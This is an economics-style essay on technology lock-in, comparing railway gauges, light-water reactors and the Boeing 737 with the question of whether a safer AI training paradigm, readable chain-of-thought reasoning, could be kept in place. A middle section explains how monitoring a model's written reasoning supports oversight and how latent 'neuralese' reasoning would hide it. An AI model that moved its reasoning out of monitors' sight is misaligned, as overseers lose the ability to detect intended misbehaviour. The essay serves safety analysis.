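# Why AI training paradigms may resist lock-in, compared with reactors, railways and aircraft

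## What lock-in is, and the argument that AI lacks it

In the economics of technology, lock-in occurs when a technology stays in use because switching to a rival would cost users more than they would gain. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a standard example. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Puffert reports in *Path Dependence* that engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. But those who would choose one today don't think the gain would repay the cost of conversion.

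Economists mostly discuss lock-in as a possible problem. But some people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems under human control and free of harmful behaviour, would welcome it, because they think one way of building AI is safer than its rivals and want developers to stay with it. Light-water nuclear reactors, railway gauges and aircraft designs seem to be encouraging precedents, since they all lasted for decades after early choices favoured them. The counter-argument is that AI lacks what held those designs in place, so a safer way of building AI would be harder to maintain than any of them.

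### Lock-in, path dependence and popularity

A technology can have the whole market without being locked in. It may just be the best one available, in which case its users will leave when something better appears. Lock-in depends on how users respond to a better rival, which current market share doesn't show. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a page of notes, says that users stay unless the gain from the new technology, with later gains counted for less than immediate ones, exceeds the switching cost. The switching cost is everything a user or developer must spend or give up in order to move. If the gain is smaller than that, staying is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by switching alone, even if everybody would be better off had they all switched together.

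Path dependence is a different idea, about how an outcome came about. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) used the term for sequences of economic change in which remote events, including chance ones, have an important influence on the outcome. A marble dropped on a surface with a single hollow will end up stuck in it wherever it lands, so its final position is hard to change but doesn't depend on history. If the surface has two hollows, an early nudge can determine which one the marble ends up in.

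David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, describes lock-in in mathematical terms: a system enters a "trapping region" around a stable equilibrium and can leave only if some outside force or shock changes the situation. On this definition, a locked-in outcome may be the best one available, no worse than the others, or one that everybody regrets.

Path dependence would mean that an early push for a particular AI design could decide which design wins, and lock-in would mean that the win lasts. The argument about AI is mainly about lock-in.

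### Three conditions that make a choice stick

David (1985) named three features of a production system that together cause lock-in: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale, and investments that are hard to reverse.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit one another. When a railway's wagons wear out, it buys new ones of the same gauge to fit the existing track, and when the track wears out, it lays new track to fit the existing wagons. Puffert uses this to explain how Stephenson's gauge has survived even though none of the original equipment built for it is still in use.

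By economies of scale, David meant those of a whole system, not a single factory. As more people adopt the system, it becomes cheaper or more useful for each of them. Trains can run straight through between railways that share a gauge, so a new line nearly always copies the gauge of the lines it will connect to. Later writers usually speak of increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Increasing returns can also come from the supply side, as makers learn by producing and the product improves.

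Both machines and skills can be investments that are hard to reverse. David's own case depended on skill, because typewriter makers could change a keyboard cheaply, but people who had learned to type on QWERTY could not be retrained cheaply.

According to Puffert, irreversible investments create the switching cost. Interrelatedness and increasing returns make gradual change impractical, and they make rapid change expensive because many separate parties have to move at once. Durable equipment alone has a much weaker effect. It keeps an obsolete technology in use only until the equipment wears out, which is not long in an industry that replaces its products as often as AI developers replace their models.

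### Arthur's model

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur built a small model in which increasing returns produce lock-in. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became a standard reference.

Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters prefer A on its merits and half prefer B. Each adopter chooses the technology with the higher current payoff and keeps it for good. The payoff is the adopter's own liking for the technology plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of it.

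Take someone who values B at 10 and A at 6, a difference of 4 units, and who gains 0.5 for each earlier adopter. With n(A) earlier adopters, A is worth 6 + 0.5 × n(A). B is worth 10 + 0.5 × n(B). This person therefore chooses A, against their own taste, when

n(A) − n(B) > (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8.

If A has 20 adopters and B has 12, both are worth 16 to someone who prefers B, so the choice is a tie. One more adopter raises A's value to 16.5, and people who prefer B now choose A, as do those who already preferred A. Every new arrival then widens A's lead, and B never gets another adopter. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical exposition, describes this threshold as an absorbing barrier because the market can cross it by chance but cannot return.

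If the people who prefer A feel just as strongly, there is a matching barrier on B's side, and the market wanders between the two until it hits one. Early chance events then have a large effect. If A happens to get three adopters ahead near the start, it is six steps from its own barrier and twelve from B's, and its chance of taking the whole market rises from one half to about two thirds, even though its merits have not changed.

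Without increasing returns, the bonus per earlier adopter is zero, and no lead is ever large enough to override people's own tastes. Everyone keeps choosing the technology they prefer, and the market settles towards an even split. When there is a bonus, the threshold is 4 divided by its size, so a bonus of 0.05 requires a lead of 80. The strength of lock-in therefore depends on the ratio of the preference that has to be overcome to the amount that each earlier adopter adds.

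The same arithmetic shows what it takes to hold a technology in place. Suppose a government wants everyone to use A, but all the adopters prefer B by 4 units. Without increasing returns, the government has to offset those 4 units with a subsidy or penalty for every adopter, for as long as it wants A to survive. With a bonus of 0.5, it can stop intervening once A's lead passes eight. By the time the lead reaches 40, A is worth 16 units more than B even to people who would have picked B on its merits. Whether AI has lock-in therefore matters for safety, because a safer design that benefits from increasing returns needs help only at the start, while one that doesn't has to compete afresh each time someone chooses a design.

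Some of Arthur's assumptions fit AI badly. Adopters in his model choose once, whereas an AI developer can choose again with each generation of models. He also found that two technologies can end up sharing the market if the bonus from adoption levels off at a different level for each. But lock-in happens in his model even though both technologies are open to everybody, with no patents, trade secrets or owners, so sceptics about lock-in can't rely on free access to a rival method to prevent it.

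### Is harmful lock-in rare?

Arthur also described a case in which the market settles on the worse technology. Technology A has a payoff of 10 for the first adopter, rising by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. Each adopter who considers only the current payoff chooses A, although B would have a higher payoff than A once it had passed thirty adoptions.

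In 1995 the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that traps of this kind need very special conditions. They separated three degrees of path dependence:

- **First-degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is no worse than the alternatives. The victory of VHS over Betamax, two formats for home video recorders, would count if the formats had been equally good.
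- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to have been inferior, but nobody could have known at the time. People may regret it, but they made no avoidable mistake.
- **Third-degree:** the outcome is inferior, and somebody knew or could have found out, and a feasible way to a better outcome existed even after counting all the costs of getting there.

Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought it rare. Arthur's example qualifies only if adopters know nothing beyond their own immediate payoff, while someone else knows that B is better and fails to profit from it. Such a person could buy the rights to B, pay early adopters to use it and recover the money later. Across a hundred adopters, Arthur's payoffs total 1,450 units for A and 1,750 for B, so the owner of B could outbid the owner of A. Their historical example is VHS. Betamax had the American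 market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS tapes ran longer, and by mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

David replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had made serious lock-in rare by definition, because rational people would already have escaped if everyone involved stood to gain after paying every cost of escape. The definition also treats the cost of escape as given, though that cost may result from the earlier choice and may once have been avoidable. Puffert adds a historical counterexample, the undersized coal wagons that British railways kept until after the Second World War. One study he cites estimated that replacing them and the associated infrastructure could have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent. He concedes that even this case may not meet the strict definition, because nobody has worked out what the necessary legal changes would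 have cost.

The dispute is mostly about whether markets get stuck with bad products, but it also has implications for AI safety. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, whenever users would gain more from leaving a technology than switching would cost them, somebody will find a way to profit from moving them. That helps users of inferior keyboards and video recorders, but it threatens any design whose main advantage is safety, because much of the benefit of safety goes to people other than the buyer. Buyers would treat a safer but less capable AI system as an inferior product, and competitors could profit by displacing it.

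### Models, architectures and training paradigms

Whether AI has lock-in also depends on what counts as the technology. A model is a single trained system, such as one version of a chatbot. An architecture is the arrangement of computations inside a model. A training paradigm is broader than either. It is the general method developers use to make AI systems, including what the systems learn from, how they are rewarded and how they reason.

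AI architectures and training paradigms change at different speeds. Nearly all of the most capable systems use one architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017. The training paradigm has changed faster. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes chatbots as dominant from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until December 2024, when reasoning models took over. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering.

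*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot paradigm in which nearly all of the training pressure came from data that people had written or judged. Reasoning models rely heavily on rewards for reaching the right final answer. Both paradigms use the transformer, so its long life isn't evidence that training paradigms last. But this two-year span is only one observation, and someone could fairly describe reasoning training as an addition to the chatbot recipe rather than a replacement for it.

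### The running example: reasoning that people can read

Here, a "safer paradigm" is a training paradigm that its advocates think is easier to align or oversee than its rivals. The main example is the paradigm in which models reason in readable text. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought. It is useful for safety because a person or a second AI system can read it and look for signs that the model intends to misbehave.

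The text is readable partly because of how transformers work. A transformer produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece, the computation passes through a fixed stack of layers from bottom to top, and only the finished piece of text can return to the bottom, as part of the input for the next. Any long chain of consecutive steps therefore has to pass through the text. Latent reasoning, also called neuralese, removes that requirement. The model carries its intermediate results forward as internal numbers rather than words, so it can reason at length while writing little or nothing that anyone could read. Korbak and colleagues expect such models to lose the safety advantage of a readable chain of thought.

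Readable reasoning gives a partial view of how a model reaches its answers. A model can do shorter stretches of reasoning inside its layers without writing them down, and training can push the text away from ordinary language. Advocates of readable reasoning claim only that this partial view is worth keeping. It would be hard to keep if latent reasoning gave better answers for the same money.

### The argument in five premises

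People have suspected for some time that AI has little lock-in. In an early discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, participants looked for examples of lock-in among the competing technical paths to advanced AI. The author who opened the discussion suggested that researchers who train systems by trial and error might get used to writing down a reward in advance, as they usually do, and build their textbooks and software around it, even though learning the reward from human judgements was probably safer. But the author considered this a fairly weak form of lock-in that could not withstand much pressure in the other direction, and guessed, without any measurements, that researchers would flock to the alternative if the AI company DeepMind showed it to be clearly superior.

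Put in full, the argument that AI lacks lock-in has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Retraining is cheap. A developer can move to a different paradigm in its next training run, for little more than it would have spent anyway.
2. Little of the hardware is specific to one paradigm. The same chips and data centres can serve its rivals.
3. Developers and researchers publish openly, so a rival method soon becomes available to anyone able to use it.
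4. Many developers can train capable models, and no small group of them can hold the rest to a shared choice.
5. There is no certifying gate, meaning a body whose approval a design must have before anyone can use or sell it.

Conclusion: a safer AI paradigm would be harder to maintain than any historical precedent.

The premises address David's conditions unevenly. Cheap retraining and general-purpose hardware both count against irreversible investment, and the hardware premise also counts against interrelatedness. Open publication and the number of developers bear on coordination, meaning how easily one party can leave and whether anyone can stop it. The missing gate is a matter of law and institutions and isn't on David's list.

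All five premises are compatible with increasing returns. Developers could have cheap retraining, flexible chips and open journals, and the paradigm in use could still keep improving because everyone is working on it. Arthur's threshold would then exist for AI too, and the open question would be how large it is. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that whole sciences stay with inferior methods because of graduate training, notation, funding and peer review, none of which involves much equipment. His evidence is a series of historical sketches, and it is hard to show that an undeveloped method would have been better. Still, the mechanisms he describes could operate in AI research, and the five premises barely cover them.

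Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to become significant before or during the deployment of advanced AI. He reasons from historical analogy, which he describes as mainly heuristic, so his view is a reason to check the premises of the argument that AI lacks lock-in, but it doesn't refute them.

### Weak lock-in and hard to keep are separate claims

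The argument conflates the claim that AI has weak lock-in with the claim that a safer paradigm would *therefore* be harder to keep in place than any precedent.

Suppose that a developer uses the safer paradigm and a rival paradigm appears. Write G for what the developer would gain from the rival, S for the cost of switching, and P for any penalty that a law, an agreement or angry customers would impose for leaving. The developer stays as long as

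G < S + P.

Weak lock-in means that S is small, but it does not determine G or P. If the safer paradigm is also the most capable one, G is negative and developers will stay with it even with no switching cost. They will also stay if a government attaches a large enough penalty to leaving. The second claim therefore also requires G to be large and P to stay small even if governments or the developers themselves try to raise it, and the five premises do not establish either condition. The lack of a certifying gate shows only that one source of P is missing today.

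The words "any historical precedent" make the claim harder to support. Reactors, railways and aircraft are famous partly because they lasted, so a fair comparison would also include technologies that people tried to keep in place, for safety or other reasons, despite strong commercial pressure to switch and little sunk investment to discourage it. If some of those efforts failed quickly, a safer AI paradigm could be hard to keep without being the hardest case on record.

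When S is small, lock-in is weak, so developers are less likely to keep to a safer paradigm without interruption but can return to one more easily. A developer that left readable reasoning for something more capable could return easily if the skills survived and something, perhaps an accident or a new law, had changed its view of G or P. A country that has laid its railways to the wrong gauge cannot change them so easily.

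## What held reactor, railway and aircraft designs in place

Railway gauges, the light-water reactor and the Boeing 737 are standard examples of designs that lasted, but they lasted for different reasons, and different people could have decided to abandon each one. Railways do sometimes change gauge, and in 1886 those of the American South converted 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours. The light-water reactor has dominated nuclear power for half a century with no comparable change. Boeing still sells versions of the 737, which American regulators first approved in 1967.

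### How a railway gauge binds neighbours

In Arthur's model, every earlier adopter makes a technology more attractive, wherever that adopter is, but a railway benefits mainly from sharing a gauge with the lines it connects to. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890*, adapted the model to a grid in which each cell is a railway line whose builders choose a gauge. The first builders in an empty region use their engineer's preferred gauge. Later builders place more value on connecting, so they copy it, and the gauge spreads until it meets an area that uses another. His simulations typically ended with a fairly uniform gauge within each region but several gauges across the continent. Small accidents, such as which line came first, decided which gauge each region used.

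The real history of railway gauges looks much like the simulation. The promoters of one line bought a surplus New Jersey locomotive, reportedly because they liked its whistle, and built their track to fit its gauge of 4 feet 10 inches. As a result, most of Ohio's early railways used that gauge. By the 1860s North America had nine gauge regions. In 1865, a train starting from an average point on the network could reach only 18 percent of the continent's track before the gauge changed.

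These breaks of gauge were expensive. In the 1850s each one held up through freight for a full day while labourers moved the goods from one train to another, according to *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019). Railways later lifted each car with a steam hoist and swapped its wheels. This required yards full of spare wheel sets, and the mismatched cars had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

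Even so, a company could seldom solve the problem by converting alone. Converting a line in the middle of a gauge region would cut it off from all its neighbours. Converting a line on the edge would gain little, because the break of gauge would move from one end of the line to the other. So even if every company in a region preferred the continental gauge, each could be right not to convert first.

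### The 1886 conversion

By the early 1880s nearly all American railways outside the South had a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, and most of those in the South had one of 5 feet. Southern railways began converting at the edges of the region, among lines with a lot of traffic to other regions. The Illinois Central converted 548 miles in July 1881, a connecting line followed in 1882, and the Mobile and Ohio converted in 1885. Puffert calls this a bandwagon, since each conversion raised the value of the next. The conversions also created new breaks of gauge inside the South, which hurt the companies that had not converted.

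Most of those companies belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, formed in 1875 to stop price wars. It enforced its agreements well. Members deposited 20 percent of their revenue with it in advance, its agents recorded their traffic at stations, and it denied through traffic to railways that refused to join. At its July 1885 convention, members decided to convert the following year. In February 1886 they fixed the dates and chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, which matched the Pennsylvania Railroad's and was close enough to standard gauge for trains to run on both.

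Crews spent the weeks before the gauge change loosening track and adjusting some of the locomotives and cars. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May. Teams then worked along each line, moving one rail three inches inwards and refastening it. Trains were running by the evening of 1 June, though work on the remaining locomotives and cars went on for months. The share of Southern track that standard-gauge trains could use rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

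Gross estimates the total cost at at least $1.2 million, or about $92 a mile, by extrapolating from one large railway's accounts. A smaller railway spent nearly twice as much per mile, and Puffert gives a figure of about $150 a mile. The smaller railway spent roughly 1.6 times what breaks of gauge had directly cost it the previous year, so it could expect to recover the money in about nineteen months.

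Changing the gauge was cheap because most of the money in a railway goes into the roadbed, which a narrower track can also use. The investment was enormous and durable, but very little of it was specific to the 5-foot gauge. Whether AI is locked in similarly depends on how much of the investment a change of design would make useless, which can be far less than developers have spent.

Gross argues that the cartel gave the companies a place to agree on a conversion date and kept freight rates up afterwards, so they could recover the cost of converting. On the shorter routes he studied, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent at the expense of steamships, while prices hardly changed and total shipments did not grow measurably faster than on longer routes. He thinks that without collusion or mergers the change might not have happened at that time or on that scale. But the Illinois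 Central and the Mobile and Ohio converted even though they were outside the cartel. The South would probably have changed gauge without a cartel, but more slowly, with some breaks of gauge lasting years longer.

Elsewhere in North America, large companies also leased or bought the lines on both sides of a break of gauge, or paid a neighbouring railway to change its gauge. In the 1860s, two American railways paid a substantial share of the cost of a third rail across southwestern Ontario because it would join their networks.

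The Netherlands and the German state of Baden both abandoned their broad gauges in the 1850s, according to *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert 2001). Spain and Russia, which traded little by rail with the core of Europe until their networks had grown large, never converted. Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting Spain's network. Spanish railways have been fitting dual-gauge sleepers during routine maintenance, which lowers the cost of a future conversion a little each year without committing anyone to it.

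### Reactors: a head start from submarines

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away and, in most designs, a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Heavy-water reactors use water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and can run on natural uranium. The early British and French power reactors used graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant. In the early 1950s, nobody knew which of these would make the cheapest electricity.

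In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traces the outcome to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, chose a pressurised-water reactor for submarines. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*, but it was less reliable. Rickover's group entered civilian power almost by accident. When its project to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier was in danger, Rickover proposed a land-based power station as a fallback that would keep the research going. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that ran American nuclear development, wanted to do more research before building the station but lost the argument.

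That station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957. A history published by the Naval Submarine League describes it as the first purely commercial nuclear power plant in the world. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. The two main suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had also finished or started eight power reactors in America and Europe. No other reactor design had given its builders nearly as much paid experience.

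In 1963 General Electric announced a plant at Oyster Creek under a turnkey contract, in which the builder fixes the price in advance and bears any overrun. It promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the figure the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on their 14 turnkey plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), but many utilities took the low prices as a guide to real costs and ordered more plants without a fixed price. Utilities had ordered most of the plants before reliable cost figures were available. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had operated for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was designed to produce 926.

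This is close to Liebowitz and Margolis's proposed remedy for bad lock-in, paying early adopters. But at Oyster Creek, the company offering the subsidy already had the leading technology. Subsidising early adopters helps whichever company can afford to do it, which may not be the one with the best design.

Europe followed the United States in adopting light water reactors. American subsidies for reactors in Europe covered only types tested in the United States. Cowan also describes a loop in which American orders persuaded Europeans that light water worked, and European orders then reassured American utilities. Britain and France spent about fifteen years promoting gas-graphite reactors. The French sold the last one to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered them, according to a passage by the historians Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water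 Reactor Market Dominance*. By the end of 1975, only Canada's heavy-water design, CANDU, remained a potential competitor.

Over time, more people could have chosen a different reactor, but each had less influence. In the early 1950s a handful of American officials could have backed another design. By the late 1960s dozens of utilities were choosing separately, and none could create a supply chain for a rival. National governments still could, and Canada's did. deLeon (1979), in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, explains that a government might keep paying for a design that no longer makes economic sense because it fears unemployment or the loss of an important industry, or doesn't want to admit failure. These motives can protect an unusual national design as easily as a dominant one.

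### Why utilities kept their reactors, and kept ordering the same kind

Plant lifetimes explain why existing reactors stayed in service. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) quotes a 1983 study that estimated a new plant would cost $2–3 billion and take 12 to 14 years to build. In 1988 electricity from the average privately owned American nuclear plant cost 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which about 3.4 cents paid for the plant itself. Closing the plant would save only the other 2.3 cents or so, for fuel and operation, so a replacement had to supply electricity for less than that, construction included. Electricity from the average coal plant cost 3.1 cents. American reactor licences initially run for 40 years, and regulators have extended most of them by another 20.

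None of this explains why a utility building a new plant would choose light water again, but experience with the design partly does. Cowan cites an estimate that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent and that completing a second cut it by a further 4 percent. Gains that shrink this fast would let a rival design catch up after a few plants. But somebody would have to pay billions of dollars for each of those plants while the established design was available with its early mistakes already corrected.

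Licensing adds to the advantage of light-water reactors. John Lindberg, a researcher on nuclear risk communication, argued in NEI Magazine that safety regulation developed alongside these reactors and was shaped by them. The American rules are especially detailed, so a developer using a different coolant has to show how requirements written for water-cooled reactors apply to its design. This can happen even if the regulator doesn't favour light water, because it knows more about it.

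Events in 2026 partly test that argument. On 4 March the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. The commission's *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years* (2026) describes this as the first approval in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor that does not use light water. The Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) calls it the first such permit the NRC has ever issued. Permits before 1975 came from the Atomic Energy Commission, which the NRC replaced as regulator that year.

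TerraPower had applied in March 2024, so the review took two years (Power Magazine, *A Historic First*). TerraPower began building the 345-megawatt plant in April (Nuclear News, *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer*, 2026).

A second approval came on 10 November, for four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) describes the permit as the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. It was the commission's third "advanced reactor" permit of the year, but that label can also cover new light-water designs. The March approval was the first for any commercial reactor in nearly a decade, so there were none in 2025, although the commission did approve an updated light-water design from NuScale that year.

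Both companies still need operating licences, and two permits don't amount to an industry, but the permits do show that a well-funded company can cross the licensing barrier in about two years. The Texas plant fits Lindberg's suggestion that a new design should start in a niche where light-water reactors are weak. It will mainly make high-temperature steam for Dow and sell spare electricity to the grid (gHale, 2026, *Construction Permit Approved for TX Nuclear Facility*).

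The 40-year gap may be weaker evidence of lock-in than it seems, because a design can easily stay in place when there are few buyers. When the National Research Council reported in 1992, no American nuclear plant ordered since 1973 had gone into construction, largely because demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected. AI developers start new training runs all the time, so they would have regular chances to replace a design.

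### Aircraft: the advantage of an old certificate

Before airlines can put an airliner into service, it needs a type certificate, which is a regulator's finding that the design meets airworthiness standards. The manufacturer submits analyses and the results of ground and flight tests for the whole aircraft, and an all-new design must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies. Developing an all-new airliner usually takes most of a decade and costs more than ten billion dollars.

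A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft can ask the regulator to amend the old certificate instead of applying for a new one. In the United States, the changed aircraft must in principle also meet current standards, but older standards can still apply if the change is not significant, if it doesn't affect the part in question, or if meeting the new standard would add little safety or be impractical. The manufacturer therefore has less to redesign and prove, and it already has factories, tools and suppliers.

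Pilot training is a second reason to modify an existing design. A pilot needs a type rating to fly a large jet, and in the United States one rating covers every version of the 737. An airline that buys the latest version can move its crews over with a short course on the differences and assign any pilot to any aircraft in the fleet. Southwest Airlines built its business around flying only 737s. Switching to an entirely new design would require more retraining, the same obstacle that David found with typists.

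Both advantages shaped the 737 MAX. Boeing had been considering an all-new successor when Airbus announced a version of the A320 with more efficient engines in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Boeing decided the next month to put new engines on the 737. Competition strengthened lock-in here rather than breaking it, because Boeing could answer Airbus years sooner by amending an old certificate than by applying for a new one.

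The 737 sits low to the ground because this made it easier to load at small airports in the 1960s, when it was designed. The 737 MAX's engines were too big to fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. That changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and in the original version a single faulty sensor could trigger it. MCAS was a factor in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

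In a 2020 report, the US House transport committee found that Boeing had worked hard to ensure that pilots moving from the previous 737 to the 737 MAX would not need simulator training. Boeing's contract with Southwest promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. The committee connected the goal of avoiding this training to Boeing's decisions to play down MCAS, a flight-control system, and leave it out of pilots' manuals.

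The 737 design stayed in use even after the crashes. US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, required software changes and simulator training, and then let it fly again on the amended certificate. Congress had set a deadline at the end of 2022, after which new aircraft would need a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. Boeing argued that giving them a different cockpit from other 737s would itself be a risk, and Congress lifted the deadline in return for other safety improvements.

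Unlike a Southern railway in 1885, Boeing could have switched designs on its own. No law required it to keep the 737, and it had designed new aircraft before, but certification made a new design more expensive than a revised one. Airlines could switch too, by paying to retrain crews and run a mixed fleet, and many bought the A320. The 737 locked in Boeing and the customers who had organised themselves around it, but Airbus's success means that it never locked in the whole market.

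A reasonable argument for the exceptions is that parts that have flown for decades have a known safety record, while a redesign can introduce new faults. But an international panel of regulators that reviewed the MAX's approval in 2019 recommended assessing a changed aircraft as a whole, because modest changes can interact in ways that a part-by-part review misses.

### Did lock-in protect the safer design?

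The light water reactor is a poor example of a design that people kept because it was safer, which is the precedent someone hoping to lock in a safer kind of AI would want. Cowan's paper describes it as the inferior technology, which won because the Navy had developed it first. Park (2012) goes further in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, arguing that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. A blog post on nuclear power, *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018), similarly describes light water as having blocked options that were both safer and cheaper.

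Cowan's evidence that light water was inferior is mostly about operating performance and cost. Heavy-water reactors had the better average record up to 1987. Giving each country equal weight makes light water's average much better, because Belgium and Sweden had excellent results, but it still trails heavy water's. Lindberg adds that light-water reactors use fuel inefficiently and handle waste poorly.

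There are good replies to this. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* reactor looked superior on paper but proved less reliable. Cost estimates from 1954, which Cowan cites, put one light-water design cheapest at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 0.65 for a fast breeder and 1.03 for a sodium-graphite reactor. The engineer who compiled them warned that even the largest difference might be within the margin of uncertainty. In France, the state utility EDF, which had run gas-graphite reactors itself, pressed for light water on grounds of cost and prevailed in 1969. Cowan could answer that by then the comparison was between a heavily developed technology and a neglected one, and that American suppliers' prices were too optimistic.

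Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had been the survivor. This makes the dispute very hard to settle, because it means comparing the existing industry with one that nobody built. Given the evidence available in the 1950s, choosing light water was at most second-degree path dependence, a mistake visible only in hindsight.

How reactor designs rank on safety depends on the type of failure. If a light-water reactor loses its water, it also loses its moderator, and the chain reaction stops. At Chernobyl, where graphite was the moderator, the reaction sped up as the cooling water boiled away. But light-water fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops and can melt without cooling, as happened at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. Designers of small gas-cooled reactors aim to prevent melting by using fuel that withstands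 much higher temperatures.

The claim that light water is less safe is therefore unproven. There is better support for the claim that lock-in does not depend on a design's safety. Light water got its lead from submarines, and that lead would have grown in the same way whether the design was the safest available or the most dangerous. Railway gauge spread for reasons that had little to do with accidents. Aircraft certification does screen for safety, but once a design has passed, the lower cost of amending its certificate favours it over a new design that might be safer. Lock-in will favour a safer AI paradigm only if people first get that paradigm into the lead.

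Staying with one design has a safety benefit, because operators learn its faults. Light-water plants run more reliably than they once did, and regulators responded to accidents by requiring more backup systems. But Lindberg found no sign that those accidents had pushed governments or utilities towards other reactors. He expected a loss of confidence in light water to end nuclear construction rather than lead to a different design.

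## Whether retraining is cheap enough to prevent lock-in

A utility that loses confidence in its reactor design must either keep running the plants for decades or write off billions of dollars. AI developers replace their models every year or two anyway, and could change paradigm when they do. The first premise is that a developer can change its training paradigm at the next model generation for a small fraction of what it already spends.

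Whether a developer switches to a new training method depends on how the cost compares with the gain, not just on whether its budget can cover the cost. A switch that takes a small share of a $50 billion budget can still cost more than the new method is worth.

### When switching pays

Suppose a rival paradigm would be worth g dollars a year more to a developer than its present one, and the advantage would last T years. If changing over costs C, switching pays when

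g × T > C.

This is the earlier comparison of a gain with a switching cost, except that it splits the gain into a yearly amount and a duration and ignores any penalty for leaving. Here are two illustrative cases, with made-up numbers:

| | Fleet of ten reactors | Family of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly advantage of the rival (g) | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Years it lasts (T) | 40 | 1 |
| Total gain (g × T) | $20 billion | $1 billion |
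| Switching cost (C) | $50 billion | $0.3 billion |

The utility keeps its reactors. The AI developer switches, and recovers its money in less than four months.

When the utility's plants wear out, it has to build ten new ones anyway, so C is then only the extra cost of an unfamiliar design. If that is $1 billion a plant, switching costs $10 billion in all and gains $20 billion. But most of the gain is decades away. Discounted at 5 percent a year, it is worth about $8.6 billion today, so the utility orders the old design again. An AI developer is nearly always in the position of a utility with worn-out plants, because it is about to train a new model anyway. Unlike the utility, it doesn't have to wait forty years for the benefit.

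T is short in AI because competitors catch up quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, expects most capabilities of the best models to be widely available in less than a year. Rolfes (2026), in the investor note *Anthropic*, says a lead on benchmarks lasts 6 to 12 months. If the developer in the table expected competitors to copy the new method within three months, it would spend $0.3 billion to gain $0.25 billion, so it would do better not to go first.

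Once a competitor has switched, a developer that stays with the old method loses business until it switches too, so T is no longer three months. Fast copying therefore somewhat discourages the first developer from leaving a shared paradigm, but does very little to discourage the second.

### What a training run costs

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives a cost of about $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, since the three figures are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

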